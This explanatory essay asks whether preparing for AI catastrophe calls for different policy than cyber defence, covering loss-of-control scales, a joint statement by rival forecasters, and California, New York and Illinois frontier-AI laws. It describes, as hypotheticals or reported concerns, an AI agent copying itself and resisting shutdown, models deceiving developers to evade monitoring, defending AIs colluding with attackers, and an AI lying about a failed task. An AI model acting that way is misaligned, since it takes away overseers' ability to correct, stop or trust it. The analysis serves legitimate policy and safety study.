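# Does preparing for an unlikely AI catastrophe call for different policy from preparing for cyberattacks?

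## The two kinds of risk and the claim that one policy serves both

Governments already prepare for cyberattacks. They warn companies about software flaws, set security rules for power grids and hospitals, and rehearse their response to network failures. Some AI researchers warn of a much worse outcome, in which AI kills most of humanity or takes control of the future from humans. A common view is that the small chance of such a catastrophe should change very little about what these governments do, since most protection against it is also good protection against ordinary risks like cyberattacks.

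People disagree about how small the chance of an AI catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). No other area of public safety would treat a risk of that size as small. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. "Unlikely" is therefore an assumption that makes extra measures harder to justify, and many people who want such measures do not share it.

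### Two kinds of harm, and loss of control

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over its future. None has happened, so any example is hypothetical. Axios describes a scenario in which an AI system helps build far more capable versions of itself before people can understand them. If those versions are misaligned, meaning that they work against human goals, people may have little chance to contain them before they act.

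Conventional disruption is serious but recoverable harm of a kind societies have already experienced, such as a cyberattack, a large outage or a wave of fraud. In a standard example from 2017, the malicious software NotPetya spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target (Federation of American Scientists, *Converging Risks*, 2026). The organisations it hit lost a great deal of money and then rebuilt their systems.

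Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to manage its servers. The agent copies itself to rented machines and keeps running after the company orders a shutdown. If engineers find and delete every copy within a week, the episode is an expensive disruption. If nobody ever can, and the agent keeps gaining money and computing power, the episode could end in catastrophe. Loss of control can be reversed at most points before it becomes a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for example if a person used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

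Official definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also covers cases in which people cede control passively and no AI system resists them.

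*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) turned this disagreement into a scale. It plots 12 scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction. The boundaries are rough because the axes are arbitrary and economic damage stands in for both quantities. Even so, the scale shows that a law can address loss of control without addressing extinction.

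### Four differences that could matter for policy

The two risks differ most plainly in whether people can recover. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the same companies and governments were still there to repair the damage. After an AI catastrophe, nobody would be left to repair it, or the survivors would lack the power to do so. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, and argues that catastrophic cases merit different treatment and urgency. This difference affects where money should go, because backups and spare equipment reduce the harm from a successful cyberattack but would be useless after an irreversible catastrophe. Resilience, the ability of a society or system to absorb an attack or failure and recover from it, can still help earlier, while people can stop the AI system.

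Societies also learn from conventional disruption, because it keeps happening. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity, give the example of computer worms in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Worms, programs that spread by themselves through networks, caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software makers responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their code automatically and getting better at issuing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

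A catastrophe allows no second attempt, so any lessons have to come earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will learn them from smaller failures. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail at low-stakes work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The argument is weakest for a system that behaves well in tests but differently once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. People who expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task, doubt that detection methods would keep up.

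Researchers can learn something about the risk before a disaster happens by tracking precursors, such as whether an AI system resists shutdown or can copy itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends this as a way to assess loss of control more concretely. Whether this is enough depends on timing. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask of any proposal whether the evidence for or against it will arrive before the harm is locked in.

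Insurance also depends on past events. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that no such set of cases exists for extinction by AI. A payout after extinction would also help no one. Companies can buy limited cover against cyberattacks, and a premium that falls when a company improves its security gives it a financial reason to do so. A developer whose product slightly raises the chance of catastrophe pays no such premium, so prevention depends on regulation and the developer's own restraint. The contrast is weaker for extreme cyberattacks, because insurers also struggle with an attack that hits thousands of customers at once or one that a hostile state carries out.

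The adversary may also differ. Governments can threaten criminals with arrest and states with sanctions, but those threats may not deter an AI system, which may already be inside its developer's network with legitimate access. The Federation of American Scientists finds that views of AI divide over who or what the relevant actor is. People who see only human actors tend to find worries about controlling AI exaggerated, while those who think an AI system could become an actor see gaps in plans that cover only human misuse.

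Many defences work regardless of who is attacking. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity protect against misaligned AI as well as against criminals. Stix and colleagues apply to AI systems the old security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. How well these defences work depends on how capable the system is. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes the idea that controls are sufficient if the system itself is misaligned. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

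The two risks overlap because a cyberattack can be a step towards catastrophe. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and modify the model without its developer's safeguards. An AI system that had escaped its operators would probably have to break into other computers to keep running. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more broadly that harm from existing AI can magnify other threats to humanity's survival, although it proposes mechanisms without estimating their likelihood. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the research field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. If these arguments are right, ordinary cyber defence already lowers the chance of catastrophe somewhat, even where no government counts this as a benefit.

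### The overlap claim

The overlap claim is that most measures worth taking against an AI catastrophe are also worth taking against conventional disruption. Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021) made an early, related proposal that people with near-term and long-term concerns could agree on AI policies without sharing their reasons. The overlap claim runs in only one direction, so it is consistent with the fact that plenty of useful work against payment fraud has no bearing on extinction. The word "most" can also mislead, because a single halt to AI development could cost more and have a greater effect than a dozen reporting rules.

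People who appeal to overlap can mean any of three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

In one version of the claim, the measures that help against one harm are also recommended against the other. Good evidence supports this version. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined the *AI 2027* team in supporting transparency, independent audits and more technical expertise in government. The Federation of American Scientists also found measures that rival camps could support for different reasons, but warned that "the camps obviously do not imply identical policies".

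One version of the claim is that the same measures should come first against both kinds of risk. This is harder to establish than agreement on a list of measures, because a budget or a legislative calendar forces policymakers to choose among them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that governance has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks from AI, but concedes that resources are limited. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to put resilience at the centre of their strategy. Someone whose main worry is superintelligence could gladly fund better hospital security and still rank it well below alignment research.

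The right amount of a measure can depend on which harms a government wants to prevent, so one policy may not serve both risks if that means using the same amount of each measure. If conventional disruption is the only concern, spending on computer security should rise until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm. If the same spending also lowers the chance of catastrophe, the next dollar still buys more than a dollar of benefit, so the government should spend more. Let D(x) be the conventional harm that spending x prevents, and K(x) the expected catastrophic harm it prevents. The best amount against disruption alone is where D′(x) = 1, and the best amount against both harms is where D′(x) + K′(x) = 1. With diminishing returns, the two amounts are the same only if K′(x) is zero at the first.

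If more of a measure would further reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, anyone who thinks such a catastrophe is possible should expect it to justify a different amount of that measure than cyberattacks do. The dispute is about whether the difference is trivial or enormous, which depends on how much a government should spend when people disagree about the probability.

### Four types of measure

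We can use the same comparison to sort individual measures. Let C be the cost of a measure, D the conventional harm it prevents, and K the expected catastrophic harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss.

| Type of measure | Condition | What the case for it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Justified by disruption alone | D is greater than C | Conventional harm is enough |
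| Justified jointly | D and K are each less than C, but D + K is greater than C | Both harms, counted together |
| Justified almost wholly by catastrophe | D is close to zero and K is greater than C | The chance of catastrophe |
| Conflicting | D and K have opposite signs | A judgement about which harm matters more |

Incident reporting, which requires AI developers to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong, belongs in the top row if it is cheap and helps others fix the same weakness. A worldwide halt to developing more capable AI belongs in the third row, because protection from cyberattacks could hardly make up for the economic benefits lost.

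Joint justification is easy to miss because a person who counts only one of the two harms will reject the measure. One example may be protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service, which costs far more than protecting them against ordinary thieves. Jointly justified measures and those that rest almost wholly on catastrophe make up the catastrophe-only measures, whose benefits exceed their costs only if a lower chance of catastrophe counts as a benefit. The overlap claim implies that this group is small compared with the measures that conventional disruption already justifies.

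Some measures that reduce one kind of risk could increase the other, and Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in each direction. Releasing powerful models openly makes defensive tools more widely available and increases competition, but it could lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls. Nonproliferation, policy that limits who can obtain a dangerous capability, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market, so a flaw in one model would expose every product that relies on it. They doubt that compromise between the camps can work for such measures.

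How a measure is classified also depends on who classifies it, because K includes a probability. A measure that passes easily on Hubinger's estimate fails for somebody who puts the probability near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to calculate K because they think such probabilities have no sound basis. They look instead for policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions about AI turned out to be wrong.

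### Two opposed conclusions

Some people conclude from this overlap that the case for a measure can leave out extreme scenarios, because mentioning extinction adds little but controversy if cyberattacks already justify the measure. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards this view. They want help for under-defended schools, hospitals and small agencies, and better screening of synthetic biology orders, and they warn that treating AI as an exceptional danger invites ever heavier restrictions. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also puts urgent harms first, and suggests that work on today's misaligned systems may yield clues to the distant danger. It argued partly that AI progress had slowed by mid-2025, which now looks wrong, but its suggestion about today's systems does not depend on that.

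Others conclude that overlap is a reason to give extreme scenarios priority. The risk researcher Seth Baum has argued, about catastrophic threats in general, that a government gives up little by planning for the worst if most of the preparation is justified by its co-benefits, meaning benefits other than the one a measure was designed for. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion without relying on overlap, since it rejects labelling a risk "speculative" and then giving it lower priority. Critics of the co-benefits argument answer that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best measures against two such different harms turned out to be the same.

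## A joint statement by authors who disagree about superintelligence

If most useful measures serve both kinds of risk, people who disagree about superintelligence should still be able to agree on policy. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a list of points on which six of them agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written the forecast *AI 2027* with colleagues, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

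Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world within a decade, and think progress will speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research without people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect gradual growth. They think AI changes society only as fast as companies and institutions adapt to it, and that AI systems need real-world feedback to keep improving.

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen went there to look for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised not to find any. This makes their agreement more convincing than one from a meeting that set out to find a compromise. But the group included no one who opposes AI regulation altogether, so the agreement is little evidence of how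 such people would react to the same list.

### The policies and the reasons for them

Five of the statement's eleven points are forecasts and six concern policy. The statement includes few of the reasons particular to each side, but most of them appear in the authors' other writing.

All six want more alignment research, including work on spotting warning signs in a model's written reasoning, understanding its internal workings, supervising tasks that people cannot easily check, and predicting how it will behave in new situations. The *AI 2027* team wants this research because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor have more ordinary benefits in mind. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they credit alignment with reducing harmful output, helping to make language models commercially successful, and slowing down casual attackers.

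Cyber risk alone would justify some of this research, since no company wants a software agent on its network to ignore instructions. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that email filters and browser warnings are the best defences against phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords. Someone who cared only about cyberattacks would spend most of the money on defences like these. Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors does little against today's criminals, so a large budget for it would have to be justified by the chance of catastrophe.

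The six also agree that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They therefore oppose giving current systems autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* team fears a misaligned system that already holds power, while Narayanan and Kapoor apply the security rule of least privilege. Both sides also cite poor reliability, since they think that even in 2029 an AI system might fail to book a flight to Paris and then lie about having done it.

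Cyber risk alone justifies this rule, at least for data centres and similar infrastructure, because a hacker who hijacks an AI system gains whatever access it has. Keeping AI out also sacrifices little while the systems are unreliable. It will sacrifice more as they improve, and the case from cyber risk will weaken unless people remain worried about hijacking.

The six want developers to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe a system is safe. Independent auditors would evaluate systems during training and at the end of it, and outside researchers who look for flaws would have legal protection. The *AI 2027* team wants people outside the companies to notice a dangerous system in time to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor see audits as a way to anticipate serious failures. Disclosure and outside research into flaws place little burden on developers, and the software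 industry already relies on both, so the risk of cyberattacks is enough to justify them.

Audits during training are harder to justify this way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. An unreleased model cannot help a criminal unless someone steals it, so inspecting it during training makes most sense to people who worry about what it might do inside the developer's company.

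Stronger protection for whistleblowers raises fewer difficulties. The *AI 2027* team expects the most dangerous progress to happen inside AI companies, where employees may be the only witnesses. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules, which work only if companies tell the truth, and employees are well placed to know when they don't. An employee who discovers a hidden security breach needs the same protection, so cyber risk alone justifies strengthening it.

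The six authors want more technical expertise in government, including officials who can track AI progress, evaluate models that matter for national security and coordinate defences that organisations outside the AI industry have to put in place. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be able to respond quickly because they expect AI's effects on society to be unpredictable. The *AI 2027* team wants someone in government to recognise runaway progress. One office could do both jobs, though a government worried only about cyberattacks would hire more network specialists and fewer people who study AI research.

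All six also say that diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is generally good. Narayanan and Kapoor value diffusion because AI produces its benefits when people use it, and the whole group expects defenders to learn how to use AI against attacks. The *AI 2027* team can easily agree, because in their scenario the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a retailer's use of AI hardly affects the chance of catastrophe. Diffusion could raise or lower cyber risk, since AI can help a company find flaws in its software but also gives attackers another program to exploit, so the main case for diffusion is economic.

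The last agreement is about secret progress, and it depends more than the others on taking catastrophe seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research. The *AI 2027* team expects this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to slow it down. Both sides think rapid progress would be dangerous if kept secret, and they want information about capabilities, safety techniques, test results and incidents to reach the public quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor want this partly in case they are wrong, which they accept is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

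A government concerned only with cyberattacks would want to know about an unreleased model that was unusually good at hacking. But it would have little reason to monitor how fast a company's research was accelerating, which is what would reveal an intelligence explosion.

### Where the agreement is thin

Everyone in the group supports controls that work without alignment, but they disagree about how long such controls will last. The AI Futures Project thinks they are most useful early on, while AI is close to human level, because they buy time to find something better. Ordinary computer security, it says, assumes that attackers have limited resources and that your own software is not working against you. An intelligence agency, however good its computer security, must also make sure that its staff are not working for the enemy. The project argues that a developer of superintelligence likewise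 needs the system itself to be on its side. Defenders could not simply use AI for protection, it adds, because a misaligned defending system might collude with the attacking one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank may require a person to approve large transfers. That limit holds only if the AI system cannot trick or persuade the person, and the two sides disagree about how far beyond human ability AI could go. The disagreement continued a year after the joint statement, when *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences.

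A legislature can fund both kinds of protection today. It would have to choose between them if a developer wanted to release a much more capable system with excellent monitoring but no good evidence of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning could support the release, depending on the monitoring, while the *AI 2027* team would have strong grounds to oppose it.

Agreement on banning autonomous control of critical systems may also depend on how long the ban lasts. In a footnote to the Asterisk statement, the *AI 2027* team suggests that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once people have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will continue to control AI systems and decide how to use them. The people who fear AI more are therefore more open to eventually giving it power. Both sides could support a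 ban that applied to current systems, but the *AI 2027* team might oppose a permanent one.

All six authors call investment in alignment research important, but they do not address how much to spend. This leaves room for disagreement, as in an earlier argument over research funding. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for more research on the risks that matter if AI is a normal technology, because they thought AI safety research focused too heavily on harmful capabilities. The AI Futures Project answered that papers on topics such as bias and fairness already outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The two sides disagreed partly about what to count as safety research, but also about where additional funding should go.

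The joint statement also leaves out limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The two sides may disagree less about such limits than their reputations suggest. The AI Futures Project does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and it expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones do. But it supports some nonproliferation, such as treaties that keep advanced chips away from rogue states, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor told policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

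The two sides disagree most about halting or slowing AI development, which the statement also leaves out. The AI Futures Project had already mentioned an agreement between the United States and China to slow down as one form nonproliferation could take, and the *AI 2027* authors later published their own proposal, Plan A. The group once described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". That may be a fair count of the policies, but the disputed quarter includes those that demand the largest sacrifices. Narayanan and Kapoor would settle such trade-offs without giving much extra weight to extinction, while the AI Futures Project wants governments to remember that this could be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

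### An agreement about the period before strong AGI

The six define strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

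The authors present many of their policies as sensible in any future, but a sensible policy can stop being sufficient. Publishing safety reports would still help after strong AGI arrived, but the *AI 2027* team would not expect reports and monitoring to contain a misaligned strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say in the statement what they would support in that case. The authors also do not name an event that would show a government that AI had stopped being normal, which the *AI 2027* team thinks could happen somewhat before strong AGI. The authors said they were working together on measurements that would show which future was approaching.

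Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on this condition. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would apply even if AI systems began to improve themselves. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still does not expect a laboratory breakthrough to suddenly put everyone out of work. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called threats to humanity's existence a valid worry but said he expected AI's large effects to take decades.

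The *AI 2027* team's dates have also moved. Between the publication of their forecast and the joint statement, their median estimates for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland, and from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they had predicted, and put the likely arrival of AGI between 2029 and 2032. That range is a little earlier than the one in the joint statement, although the definitions may differ. On either set of dates, a law that takes three years to pass and enforce could take effect just as the agreement behind it was ending.

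So far, events support the group's forecast about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. All six thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI could outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to measure general intelligence. Kapoor and colleagues, who have reason to be cautious about such claims, wrote in 2026 that AI had made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

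The forecasts about autonomy are harder to judge. The group expected AI before strong AGI to be mostly a tool that could not work alone for long periods. Observer reports disappointing results for some consumer products, including a checkout service that OpenAI tested with Walmart. Poor sales are weak evidence about what the technology can do, since they may only mean that customers prefer to shop in familiar ways. Coding and research agents improved greatly over the same period. Observer also cites data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, as a sign that progress had not slowed by April 2026. The forecast that AI could not work alone for long now looks like the group's weakest.

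They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether leading AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents produced. These first results concern one field and do not rule out earlier success in others, such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

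### Backing a policy for different reasons

Constitutional lawyers call this sort of arrangement an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy and leave the deeper dispute unresolved. Stix and Maas based their proposal for cooperation on this idea in *Bridging the Gap*. Such agreements are useful when a practical problem cannot wait and nobody expects to settle the dispute soon. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

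One of their AI examples comes close to covering both cyberattacks and catastrophe. Researchers sometimes have to decide whether to publish work that others could misuse. Some people want them to be careful because criminals might exploit the work, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced AI. Both groups could support the same publication rules.

Stix and Maas also argue that experts have more influence when they present a united front. Scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These two cases don't prove the point, since governments had many other reasons for signing the treaty, but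 they illustrate the influence that people who sign a joint statement might hope to gain.

The main weakness of these agreements is that they can break when circumstances change. People who have not examined why they agree may not know when they will stop agreeing. If AI systems began to do most AI research by themselves, the *AI 2027* team would expect existing controls to fail soon and would probably ask for much stronger measures. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their whole position. A coalition that had passed disclosure laws together could split when a government most needed its advice. The Asterisk authors reduce this danger by recording several of their differences in footnotes, but do not say which events would end the agreement.

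Stix and Maas also regard such agreements as a stopgap. Settling on one policy too early may cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better one. An agreement can also be too vague to guide anyone, so Stix and Maas advise agreeing on specific actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The joint statement only partly meets that standard. A legislator could fairly easily turn "independent auditors should evaluate systems during training" into a legal duty, but the call for government expertise does not specify an agency, staffing level or budget.

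Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, looked for common ground in shared goals. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful influence in a world they share with AI systems, and rival powers remain stable enough for anyone to build such a world. In a note with the same title, Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights the report's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination.

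Goals like these could hold up better than the joint statement after strong AGI arrives, because people would still want to keep their influence. They also go far beyond what cyber risk alone would justify, since countries can improve their computer security without a new global security arrangement. But Stix and Maas's warning about vagueness applies more strongly to these goals, because two governments can agree to protect self-determination and still disagree about whether foreign inspectors may enter a data centre.

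## Laws that cover cyberattacks and loss of control with the same duties

Some of what the six authors asked for was already law when they published. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of its wording.

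SB 53 includes cyberattacks and loss of control in one definition and imposes the same duties for both. This seems to reflect the claim that the two risks call for overlapping policies, although a legislature can have other reasons for treating two risks alike.

### One definition for harms of very different sizes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by the size of a possible harm and by what the AI model does to cause it. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price.

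The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

"Catastrophic" covers much smaller harms here than it does in the debate about extinction. An AI agent that repeated the NotPetya attack could easily cause a billion dollars of damage, and the victims would rebuild as they did in 2017. Human extinction would meet the definition too, but the law gives developers the same duties for that risk as for the risk of an incident that kills 51 people.

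The definition's cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, although the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of advanced AI. An attack by a criminal gang that chose its own targets and used a frontier model to write the malicious code would probably fall outside the clause, even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage. The law therefore covers attacks in which an AI system acts on its own, which is the part of cyber risk that most resembles loss of control, but leaves out much of the hacking that companies face today.

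### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, called large frontier developers, have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover models that only the developer's staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around human oversight.

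When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This second duty addresses a concern raised in *AI 2027* about secret progress inside companies, although the public does not see these summaries.

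The law lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Compliance depends on whether a developer follows its own framework, however weak or strict it is.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

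- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The injury requirement in the first item leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly kept them, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. Yet stolen weights are one of the clearest ways an ordinary cyberattack could lead to something worse.

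Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who does not work on safety but discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

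Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the original version of New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with that of California's law. The compromise adopted much of the California law. Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

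The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amendments, defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53 and covers the same four kinds of incident. But developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators won this back from the governor, who had proposed 15 days and no duty to report before an incident was certain. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

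Illinois goes furthest of the three states by requiring an annual independent audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if the commitments in its framework were inadequate.

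The Illinois law takes effect in stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblower protection and a requirement that developers file a statement about their ownership and contacts start on January 1, 2027, and the requirements for frameworks and audits start on January 1, 2028. As of early October 2026, only California's law is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws together to work as a national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states. A voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also includes outside auditors.

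The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European AI Office published a voluntary code of practice that helps providers show they comply. For models that pose "systemic" risks, the code always requires providers to assess four dangers. CSET, a research group at Georgetown, lists these as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation.

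Cyberattack and loss of control are separate entries in this list, but the procedure is the same for both. The provider estimates how likely and severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and if not, reduces it and assesses it again. This requires more of a developer than SB 53 does, because describing a risk is not enough. The provider still has considerable discretion over what counts as acceptable. A probability that is tolerable for a hospital outage would be too high for permanent loss of control, so the same procedure can lead to very different precautions.

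### How ordinary cybersecurity law works

Europe's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They must take security measures that include backups, access controls and checks on suppliers. If an incident causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of noticing it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. EU member states had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law.

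The American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covers only reporting. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

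| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Required before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Injury from loss of control or from tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety framework and risk summaries from large developers |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as California |
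| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | Frontier developers | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as California, plus an annual audit, from 2028 |
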